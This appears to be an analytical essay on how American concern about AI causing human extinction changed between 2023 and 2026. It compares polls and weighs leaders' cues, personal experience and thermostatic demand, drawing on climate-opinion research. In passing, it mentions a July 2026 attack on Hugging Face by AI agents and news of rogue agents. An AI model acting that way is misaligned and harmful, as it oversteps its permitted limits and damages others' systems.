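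YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when the firm repeated the question in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. These figures leave out moderates, so they do not give a national total, but they make it unlikely that the total fell below its 2023 level. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and a third are conservatives, concern among everyone else would have had to fall by more than 10 points to cancel out the liberals' rise. The title of another YouGov survey that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, also suggests an increase.

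### General concern stayed high

Concern did not fall overall in the best-known American survey series on AI. Each year the Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread and the first extinction warnings appeared during that period, so the timing can't separate their effects.

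Pew's question is about AI in daily life, not catastrophe. A parent who worries about chatbots in schools might well answer "more concerned" without having thought about extinction, while someone who fears extinction but is excited about AI in medicine might answer "equally both". Respondents also weigh their concern against their excitement, so the "more concerned" share can grow because people become less excited. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

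Although the overall share of adults more concerned than excited has been flat since 2023, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center also found that 71% of adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Growing worry about jobs could keep general concern high even if people thought less about extinction.

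Measures of concern can move differently even within the same surveys. As the table shows, extinction worry and pessimism about society both fell during 2024. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share expecting AI to harm society then rose from 34% to 40%, while extinction worry barely moved and remained nine points below its April 2023 level. The difference over those few months could be partly chance. Pew's figures are better evidence that the two kinds of worry can move separately, because they varied by no more than two points from 2023 to 2025 while extinction worry fell by about nine.

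The rise in worry about extinction in mid-2025 was part of a broader rise in concern about AI. Between March and June, YouGov found that the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Growing fear about those jobs was therefore apparently not the cause of the broader rise in concern.

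In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and the same share wanted it to protect workers. The interviews took place two weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, but without an earlier poll using the same question, we can't tell how much the call changed opinion.

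The same AP-NORC poll is a reason to expect politicians' cues to have little effect. In it, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to adopt either party's view of the danger, though they may still absorb what party leaders tell them even if they distrust their policies.

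### Worry without priority

Even people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously seldom treat AI as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

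That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. They are roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely, and only about a third of those who put AI in their top two. Most voters who put AI in their top two were therefore presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs or children's safety. Rounding could change these fractions quite a lot, but not the basic pattern.

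Voters may worry about AI catastrophe without naming it among their top two issues, because other issues affect their family this month or because no candidate offers a remedy for extinction. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. The poll was taken only once, before the burst of warnings in September 2026, so it does not show whether AI's salience has risen or fallen since 2023. It does show that the share of worried people could drop by ten points and recover with almost no visible effect on elections.

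### Wording and samples

Between a quarter and three quarters of the public worry about extinction, depending on the poll, and much of that range comes from wording. In 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of adults saw AI as a threat to humanity, Business Insider reported, while the figure for the extinction question was 46%. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can have that concern without believing that AI will end the human race, and the poll also followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

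Comparing polls with different wording can produce an apparent trend in either direction. Concern appears to fall 18 points from Reuters/Ipsos's 61% in 2023 to YouGov's 43% in June 2025, but to rise 27 points from YouGov's 46% in April 2023 to Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026. Because the questions were worded differently, neither comparison is evidence that opinion changed.

Two other polls cannot fill the nine-month gap in the series between June 2025 and the end of March 2026, because even small differences in wording matter. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is close to the results for AI, but people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. An October 2025 poll for Yahoo, which Android Central covered, also used different wording.

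It is also unclear what people mean by "concerned." In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race but only 43% about the human race ending at all, although the second possibility includes the first. Apparently, naming a specific cause makes people more likely to report worry. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and a quarter about an alien invasion doing so. So some of the 46% were probably expressing mild unease rather than a settled belief that AI may kill everyone. This makes the level of concern hard to interpret, but it affects the trend less, provided people use the word the same way in each poll.

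Question order could distort the trend. In the first April 2023 poll, people answered the extinction question just after reading about "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question on the pause letter. In the second, the firm moved the pause question to the end, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and also asked about eight other threats. The result was 46% both times, which suggests that the order had little effect, unless the changes cancelled out. In the spring 2026 poll, the extinction question came last of the 30 that YouGov (2026) published, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance and the use of deadly force.

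The surveys since March 2024 are more alike because all of them covered AI at length. These surveys include both the low point and the recovery. Concern rose nine points between December 2024 and the spring of 2026, more than sampling error would normally produce. The evidence for the initial fall is somewhat weaker because it depends on comparing these surveys with the shorter polls of 2023.

The polls also sampled different populations. Those of 3 April and 20 November 2023 covered all adults, while most of the others covered only adult citizens. This difference probably matters little, since the two April polls, one of all adults and one of adult citizens, gave the same total.

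A more serious limit is that the firm surveys an opt-in panel of volunteers, whereas Pew and NORC recruit their panels by random sampling. The firm weights its volunteers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits, but weighting can't correct for traits it leaves out. In April 2023, for example, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A panel with too many AI users would have overstated national concern, but it would distort the trend only if the mix of volunteers changed.

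The firm changed its party weighting targets from 33% Democratic and 28% Republican in April 2023 to 31% and 33% by 2026. Even if the parties had differed by 10 points on extinction, the change would have moved the national figure by only about half a point.

In polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI catastrophe fell 10 points, from 46% in April 2023 to 36% around the start of December 2024. The lowest of several polls is often low partly by chance, so using it tends to exaggerate a fall. The three polls below 40% average 37%, which makes 9 points a safer estimate. If concern did not jump between polls, it stayed below 40% for at least a year (March 2024 to March 2025) and at most about 19 months (late November 2023 to late June 2025). By the spring of 2026 it was 45%, and the difference from the 2023 figure is too small to detect with polls of this size.

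## The case that leaders drive concern, with climate change as precedent

Americans' worry about climate change has swung at least as widely as their worry about AI ending humanity, and pollsters have tracked it for much longer. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Public worry about this slow, technical danger rose and fell over those six years while climate scientists' views stayed much the same, which gives a precedent to people who think leaders drive concern about AI.

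### Why worry about climate change rose and fell

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tested five possible causes of the swing. To measure concern without depending on one pollster's wording, they first combined 74 national surveys from 2002 to 2010 into an index of 36 quarterly values. The surveys contained 14 different questions from six polling organizations and reached 84,086 people, according to an Ohio State University press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012).

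The political scientist James Stimson devised this method, which compares each question's results only with results from the same question at other times. Suppose the share of people who are worried rises between two quarters from 40% to 44% on one question and from 60% to 63% on another. The first share has grown by a tenth and the second by a twentieth. The method combines these proportional changes into one estimate and ignores the gap between 40% and 60%, which may only reflect wording. It gives more weight to questions whose results usually rise and fall with the others.

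Scores on the index roughly correspond to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. Concern stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, then began climbing in early 2006 and reached about 53 in the third quarter of 2007. By the end of 2008 it was below 45 again. It rose briefly in the spring of 2009, then returned to its earlier level and stayed there through 2010.

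The table shows how the researchers measured each possible cause and what effect they found.

| Possible cause | Measures | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | Four national measures, including heat, heavy one-day rain and drought | None |
| Scientific information | Articles in the journal *Science*, stories in 15 popular science magazines, major scientific assessments | None from journal articles, small from the other two |
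| News coverage | An index of stories on three networks' evening news, in The New York Times and in three newsweeklies | Clear, but coverage itself largely followed leaders and the economy |
| Advocacy | Stories in 12 environmental and six conservative magazines, New York Times mentions of the film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Little, except from the film |
| Elite cues | Each party's statements in congressional press releases, votes on climate bills, number of hearings | Largest |

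The researchers also allowed for unemployment, economic output, oil prices and war deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. The economy had the second-largest effect. Among the elite cues, Democratic statements urging action raised concern the most, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it the most.

Concern peaked when the two parties in Congress were closest to agreement. Republicans had been voting against environmental bills less often, and Republican senators such as John McCain were openly working with Democrats on climate legislation. From 2008 Republicans voted against such bills increasingly often, with a record in 2010, and concern fell. Concern rose briefly in 2009, while House Democrats were pushing a major climate bill. Jenkins concluded that "the politics overwhelms the science" in shaping public concern.

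Few people read congressional press releases or follow individual votes, so these measures are only a proxy for the messages the public heard. In an interview about the finding, Brulle's example of an elite cue was the radio host Rush Limbaugh calling climate change a hoax. But the team had measured neither talk radio nor cable news such as Fox, according to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), a blog post that reprints the interview and the list of measures. If conservative broadcasters became more dismissive at the same time as Republicans in Congress, the analysis would attribute both groups' influence to the votes. *An Inconvenient Truth* is also hard to classify. The researchers counted the film as advocacy, but its narrator was Al Gore, a former vice president and Democratic presidential nominee. Counting it as an elite cue would make the leaders' influence look even larger.

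The whole analysis explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but the researchers had only 36 quarters of data for 18 measures, counting the news index as one and including the four background conditions. Putting 18 columns of random numbers into one equation for 36 quarters would, on average, explain about half the variation (18 ÷ 35 = 51%). The researchers may not have used every measure at once, but a high percentage is weak evidence in such a short series.

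### Leaders, news and the two parties

Most people learn what a leader said from the news, so the influence of leaders is hard to separate from the influence of news coverage. If senators' statements affected the public only through news stories, an ordinary regression that included both would show an effect only for the stories. Carmichael and Brulle later used path analysis, in which the researcher specifies which factors may influence which and estimates each link separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of statements by leaders adds 0.5 units of news coverage, and that each unit of coverage raises concern by 0.4 points. Each extra unit of statements then raises concern by 0.2 points through the news (0.5 × 0.4), plus any effect it has by other routes.

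With data through 2013, Carmichael and Brulle again found that news coverage affected concern but was largely a product of elite cues and the economy. Scientific information had no effect. Weather did influence concern this time, so the earlier finding that it made no difference may have depended on the method or the years studied. They warned that 52 quarters were too few for firm conclusions about causes, and that their fullest model probably fitted the data too closely. Path analysis also requires the researcher to assume the direction of each link. The same correlations could appear if news stories prompt senators to speak, rather than the other way round.

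A national index can hide changes within each party. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) built separate quarterly indexes for Democrats and Republicans from 2001 to 2014. It analysed changes between quarters instead of levels, so that two series would not look connected merely because both trended in the same direction.

The researchers found that partisan news outlets strengthened the views of their own side. Republicans also became less concerned when liberal outlets covered climate change more (a "boomerang effect"). The spread of scientific information raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans. Extreme weather did not raise concern in either party.

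In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. The gap between the parties was 27 points by 2001 and 42 points by 2010. In 2016, 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried. Scientists grew more certain over the same period, so the evidence alone can't explain the decline in Republican concern.

### The recession as a rival explanation

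The fall in concern after 2007 coincided with the worst American recession since the 1930s. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) found that concern about climate change fell when unemployment rose. People who fear for their jobs may worry less about a distant problem. Scruggs and Benegal argued that concern had fallen too suddenly for party conflict to explain, and they expected it to recover once the job market did.

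The order of events slightly favors politics over the economy as the explanation for the decline in concern. Concern peaked in the third quarter of 2007, the recession began that December, and the financial collapse came in the autumn of 2008. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) attributes the first decline to Republicans who began in 2007 to question how serious climate change was, but also partly to the financial collapse and the wars. The index rests on about two surveys per quarter, so a gap of a few months is weak evidence.

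A better test follows the same people over time. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz used a panel of 1,043 Americans surveyed in October 2008 and again in 2011. They compared changes in each person's climate beliefs with changes in that person's finances and in local economic conditions such as employment and house prices. If hardship reduced concern, concern should have fallen most among the people the recession hit hardest. The researchers found little evidence of this in either people's own reports or economic records.

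NCEL, a network of American state legislators who work on environmental policy, reports that the researchers found a strong correlation between changes in a congressional representative's environmental voting record and changes in constituents' climate beliefs. Permanent differences between people, such as education or temperament, can't easily explain this, because the analysis compared each person's beliefs with that person's earlier beliefs.

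The panel weakens the recession explanation without ruling it out. Concern had lost most of its earlier gains by the end of 2008, so interviews that began that October missed much of the decline. About half of the first survey's respondents did not take part in the second, though the researchers found that this did not change their results. National news about a recession can also alarm everyone, including people who keep their jobs, and comparing harder-hit people with luckier ones would miss that shared effect.

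The finding about representatives has a problem too, because a district's voting record in Congress often changes when voters elect someone else. Republicans gained 63 House seats in 2010, so in some districts opinion may have changed before voters replaced their representative.

The recession explanation is weakest on the gap between the parties in concern about climate change. Unemployment rose among supporters of both parties, but their levels of concern had been diverging since long before 2008 and stayed apart afterwards. Both explanations may well be partly right, with the economy lowering the national average and leaders' cues widening the gap.

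### Whether leaders moved first

Leaders and the public may also be reacting to the same events. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, showed that lawmakers adapted their climate agenda to news stories and outside events. If a month of alarming headlines prompts senators to speak and voters to worry, quarterly data will show speeches and concern rising together, but not which came first.

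One check is to see whether leaders' cues help to predict concern once the researcher takes account of concern in the previous quarter. If C(t) is concern in quarter t and E(t) is the strength of elite cues, the simple model is:

C(t) = a + b × E(t) + error

The stricter model adds the previous quarter's concern:

C(t) = a + r × C(t − 1) + b × E(t) + error

If b remains clearly different from zero in the stricter model, cues explain changes in opinion that its momentum does not. When Brulle and colleagues ran this version, every possible cause they tested, including elite cues, lost statistical significance. They disclosed this in an endnote and showed only the models without the extra term, citing statistical research showing that the term can hide real effects when the causes trend over time.

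This defence has some force. If Republicans turned steadily against climate bills for three years, last quarter's concern would already reflect most of their influence, so including it in the model would understate that influence. But opinion carries over from one quarter to the next, and results from a model that ignores this can look more certain than they are. The 2012 study shows that cues and concern moved together, but it doesn't establish which caused the other.

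*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides stronger evidence that leaders influence opinion by comparing issues, countries and experimental messages. Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution, though scientists broadly agree on both. If leaders cause the doubt about climate change, conservatives who take in more political news should doubt it more. Their doubts about evolution, which probably come from religion, should not depend on the news. Tesler found that news reception was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change and had no influence on their doubts about evolution.

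In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. If conservatives later rejected climate science simply because it clashed with their values, they should have rejected it then too. The United States was also the only country where political interest predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

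Tesler's survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not affect doubts about evolution. Because the researcher chose the message, public opinion cannot have produced it. The experiment is therefore the best answer to the objection about timing, although it can't show how much leaders contributed to the fall after 2007.

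People may also react against leaders they dislike. *Party cues in the news* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) presented evidence that Republican doubt about climate change grew partly as a backlash against Democratic leaders. This is compatible with the finding that Democratic statements raised national concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wave of Democratic statements raises concern by 8 points among Democrats (35% of adults) and 3 points among independents (40%), but lowers it by 4 points among Republicans (25%). National concern still rises by 3 points (2.8 + 1.2 − 1.0), while the gap between Democrats and Republicans grows by 12.

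In a county-level analysis of the years 1990 to 2024 that Wang co-wrote, social pressure shaped climate opinion much more than the news did. It also implied that if Republicans controlled all the media, concern in Democratic counties would rise slightly, which is consistent with backlash. Leaders may still influence opinion through social pressure, since friends and neighbours can pass on a leader's message to people who never heard it themselves.

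### The same argument for AI

The claim that leaders drove concern about AI catastrophe depends on five premises:

1. Leaders' cues about AI catastrophe changed.
2. The public heard the change.
3. People trusted the leaders who sent the cues.
4. Concern moved afterwards, in the direction of the cues.
5. Other causes would have produced a different pattern.

Leaders' cues did change, but the argument that they drive concern fits the polls best when it emphasizes the number of warnings. Executives, scientists and governments issued their most prominent early warnings in the eight months between the pause letter of March 2023 and the Bletchley summit. No warning in 2024 seems to have drawn as much attention. On Zaller's account, worry should fade when warnings do, even if nobody offers reassurance. This can account for a fall in worry that came before Vance's speech in Paris. But supporting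 the argument would require a count of warnings like the one that Brulle and colleagues made of congressional statements.

The evidence that the public heard the change in cues is indirect. Researchers can use Tesler's method to compare people who heard the cues with people who did not, using survey answers about attention to political news as a stand-in for hearing them.

In the AP-NORC poll, 44% chose one of the two parties when asked which they trusted on AI, and a cue effect among them would be large enough to show up in national polls. The largest group trusted neither party, which looks like a weak point in the case that leaders drive concern. But climate change shows that leaders can also move people who distrust them, by pushing them toward the opposite view.

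The timing supports the argument only for the first two years. Worry about extinction fell between April 2023 and December 2024, as warnings became less prominent, but it rose again by June 2025, while the White House was promoting faster development. A defender of the cue model can explain this rise as backlash. Republicans came to doubt climate change when Democrats warned about it, and Democrats may likewise have become more worried about AI because Trump and Vance promoted it. The increase among liberals since 2023 fits this explanation. But if reassurance from the White House can either lower or raise national concern, the theory fits both results, so it can be tested only when it predicts which party's supporters will become more worried and which less.

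Some rival causes would have produced a different pattern. Brulle noted that scientific information about climate change kept growing while concern rose and fell, so information could not have driven the swings. AI systems similarly became more capable every year, so if people judged the danger by what the technology could do, worry should not have fallen during 2024. A recession can't explain the fall either. US unemployment rose by less than one percentage point between April 2023 and November 2024, compared with about five points between the end of 2007 and late 2009.

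Fading novelty is harder to rule out. ChatGPT was four months old when YouGov first asked about extinction. By the end of 2024, many people had used such tools for two years without seeing anything like a catastrophe. That experience alone could have reduced their worry at the same time as leaders' warnings faded. The effect of news coverage is also hard to separate from that of leaders, because the news carried their warnings but also followed product launches and accidents. For AI, the claim that other causes would look different is the weakest of the five premises.

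It is unclear whether anyone has published a time-series study of concern about AI catastrophe comparable to the climate studies. Researchers who attempt one will have little data. YouGov's published results on extinction cover eight of the 15 quarters from April 2023 to the end of 2026. Stimson's method could fill some gaps, but only by using other questions that pollsters have repeated in the same words.

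With 36 quarters of data, a correlation between cues and concern has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the usual level. With 15 quarters it has to reach about 0.51, and with eight about 0.71. The true thresholds are higher, because these figures assume that opinion in one quarter is independent of opinion in the last, and it isn't. Splitting the same surveys by party would be more informative. Democrats and Republicans live through the same economy and the same advances in AI, so economic conditions and AI progress couldn't easily explain why concern in the two parties moved apart.

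## The case that events and experience drive concern, and leaders follow voters

Young and old people experience advances in AI differently, even if Democrats and Republicans don't. In the Pew Research Center surveys, concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, despite a dip in 2024, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups heard the same president and executives. Young adults also tend to follow politics less closely, so in Zaller's model political cues should reach them least.

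Expectations about work also changed most among young people. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% among under-30s, but only from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64. People at the start of their careers probably have the most to lose if AI takes over junior work, so the pattern suggests that people judge AI by how it may affect them. But job fears can't be the whole explanation, because the 50-to-64 group became slightly more pessimistic about jobs while becoming less concerned about AI overall.

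### Chatbots, jobs and incidents

The Quinnipiac University Poll recorded faster changes. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51%. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that by February 2026, 58% of voters thought AI had noticeably changed their lives. Perhaps Americans simply came to like AI less as they used it and saw it spread.

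However, the people who use AI most are the least negative about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* describes a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost daily. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other traits. People who like AI probably use it more, so the gap doesn't prove that using AI reassures anyone, but it makes bad experiences with chatbots an unlikely cause of rising worry. In April 2023, though, YouGov found that frequent users were more concerned about extinction, so familiarity may affect that worry differently from worry about AI's effect on the country.

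Fear about jobs also seems to come from more than personal experience. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities overall, but only 30% of workers worried that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in an earlier poll. People can't observe the national job market directly, so they learn about it from the news and from leaders' predictions, such as Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. That warning came between the two polls, so a defender of the cue model can attribute part of the rise to it.

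An AI catastrophe is even further from anyone's experience. The closest thing is an incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei cited that attack as a reason for his September warning. If the attack alarmed the public too, his warning would look influential even if nobody had listened to it. But few people can judge for themselves what an attack on a software platform implies about human survival, so most depend on reporters and executives to explain it. A poll taken between the attack and the executives' 12 September call for slower development would help separate the two influences. YouGov's published results on extinction include no poll from those weeks.

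### Data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, are a fairer test of whether experience drives opinion, because people can see them and they may raise people's power bills. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), registered voters' support for building them across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026. Opposition rose from 14% to 53%, while the White House promoted data centers throughout.

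The decline was also fairly similar across party lines. BTW Media reported that between January and July 2026, support for a data center within three miles of home fell by 14 points among Kamala Harris voters and 11 points among Trump voters, although opposition rose most among Harris voters. A shared cause such as rising power bills explains this better than in-party cues from a president who supported construction.

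Yet people who live near a data center have much the same views as everyone else about its effects on energy costs, jobs and the environment, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026). The report also found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. Many of them may not know it is there. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing*, reported a survey in which only 8% were sure they had one near their home.

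How much people had heard about data centers made more difference. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*, 67% of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This supports the main elite-cue reply to the argument from experience, which is that leaders and the media help decide which events people hear about. But people could also hear about data centers from neighbors or local campaigners, and those already angry about data centers probably read more about them.

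Anger about data centers has not visibly spread to AI in general. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys in 2026. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could easily be chance. Miquel Vila, an analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that some people oppose distant data centers because "what they oppose is AI". However, when Change Research described data centers to some voters without mentioning AI, national support was 37%, compared with 35% when it did mention AI. If most opponents were objecting to AI, mentioning it should have lowered support more, unless nearly everyone already knew the data centers were for AI.

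### Politicians who changed position

Politicians facing an election have good reason to estimate what voters will want on polling day and adopt that position before an opponent can exploit the difference. This is easiest when voters don't yet know where a politician stands. In October 2026, 46% of Americans did not know their own House candidate's position on data centers, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). The same poll shows an incentive to oppose data centers. 41% of people were less likely to support a Republican candidate described as supporting a nearby data center, and 39% were less likely to support a Democrat described the same way.

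Elliott (2026), in *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, described politicians in both parties who had changed position by August.

| Politician | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | Called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 | Announced a pause on new data centers in August 2026 |
| Mike Rogers, Republican Senate nominee in Michigan | Supported construction | Called for a one-year moratorium in August 2026 |
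| Stacy Garrity, Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania | Said in early 2026 that the state should welcome more | Backed a temporary moratorium |
| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | Promoted a large Amazon investment in 2025 | Withdrew fast-track approval |

Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship in November, changed his emphasis on data centers more than his policy. Local opposition to them had been growing in Florida since early 2026, before the Democrats made it a campaign issue (Perry 2026, *Debate about data centers emerges in Donalds-Jolly gubernatorial race*). In July Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium but supported rules to protect water supplies and electricity bills (Newborn 2026, *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers*). Elliott wrote that Donalds mocked opponents of data centers and then, within weeks,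 spent more than $2 million on a single advertisement promising to protect Florida from data centers. His promise after the election that communities could refuse data centers (Commander 2026, *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*) still fell well short of a statewide moratorium.

In most of these cases, public opinion changed first. National support for data centers had fallen by 20 points by December 2025 and by almost 30 by April 2026, and most of the reversals came that summer. In an August memo, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Ohio senator Jon Husted, who was trailing in his race. Voters acted on their opposition in November, when they approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped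 Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

Some leaders did give earlier cues. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, proposed limits on large data centers in December 2025, and by June 2026 local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums. National polls can't rule out that these officials led opinion in their own areas.

Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, reported that Trump, who cannot run for president again, kept defending data centers while politicians of both parties abandoned them. This is what one would expect if politicians follow opinion because they need votes. Most Republicans did not adopt the president's view either, since 54% of them opposed new data centers in their area in Annenberg's summer survey.

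### Telling leading from following

If leaders follow voters, opinion should change before their statements do, and the politicians most exposed to it should switch soonest. With enough data, researchers can reverse the model from the climate studies and check whether past concern predicts leaders' cues:

E(t) = a + r × E(t − 1) + b × C(t − 1) + error

Here E is the strength of leaders' warnings and C is public concern. If b is clearly positive and past warnings do not help predict concern, leaders are probably following voters. If warnings and concern each help predict the other, influence may run both ways.

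Even with this test, a politician who correctly guesses what voters will want can look like one who leads them. One solution is to compare politicians who will face voters soon with those who are retiring, since retiring politicians have less reason to guess.

Politicians and voters may have influenced each other on data centers. Opposition to having one within three miles of home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July and 50% in October. That is about two points a month before most of the August reversals and three points a month afterwards. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with politicians first following opinion and then reinforcing it.

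Politicians have less reason to follow voters on catastrophe than on data centers, because only about 2% of voters in *The Argument*'s survey both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Still, there are a few signs that they do. Senator Cramer objected to Trump's "hoax" line partly because it was unpopular. Trump softened his tone within a week of a midterm election that Democrats won decisively, though he had already accepted some guardrails in September.

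The extinction polls at first fit the view that leaders follow voters, because concern fell before the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. But concern had risen again by the end of June 2025, and a few weeks later the White House published its plan to remove AI rules. If the government had been following public concern, it would have become more cautious.

### Wanting more rules because there are fewer

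People may also ask for more regulation simply because the government has removed some. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat that calls for more heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model is a subtraction:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public wants, P is the current level, and R is the public's demand for more. Suppose people want AI rules at 70 on an invented scale of strictness and have them at 50, so R is 20. If the government cuts the rules to 40, R rises to 30, although nobody has become more afraid of AI.

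Wlezien tested the model on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. To measure R, he subtracted the share of people who thought the government spent too much on something from the share who thought it spent too little. Each 1% increase in the defense budget, after inflation, lowered this figure by about 2.7 points, controlling for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. For five types of social spending, such as health and education, a 1% increase in the combined budget lowered it by only about 0.2 points, and people hardly reacted to most of the individual budgets. Wlezien thought this was because the news carried less information about them.

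The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) used the thermostat model to dispute the claim that better Republican messaging had moved voters to the right. The model is an equally direct rival to the cue model for AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, as the thermostat model predicts for a period of deregulation. But Annenberg found no change between the spring and summer of 2026, when 68% thought the government had done too little.

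Quinnipiac's five-point rise is weak evidence for the thermostat because it is close to what sampling error could produce. The April 2025 poll also came three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it isn't a baseline from before deregulation. People may also have come to want stricter rules, since the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between the same two polls. In the invented example, raising P* from 70 to 80 has the same effect on R as cutting P from 50 to 40. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure worry separately, as Wlezien did with dislike of the Soviet Union.

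Most people probably know less about AI rules than about the defense budget. A defender of the cue model can argue that the public learns about deregulation from leaders and reporters, so the thermostatic response also depends on their messages. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien partly agree. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they argue that television and newspapers show fairly well which way policy is moving, and that the whole public responds, not just the best informed. But in their account, people use the news to learn what the government did and then react against it instead of adopting the leader's view.

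A thermostatic response also differs from out-party backlash because it should appear among supporters of both parties. If Democrats want more rules because Trump opposes them, Republicans should not join in. Majorities of both parties (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans) told Annenberg that the government had done too little, but only a change over time would be evidence of a thermostatic response. The thermostatic model may not have applied to AI in 2023, since Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, reserve it for issues that divide the parties.

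Deregulation should increase demand for rules rather than fear of extinction. It could explain the 2025 rise in worry about extinction only if some of the people who told YouGov they were concerned partly meant that nobody seemed to be in charge.

### Boredom and awareness of costs

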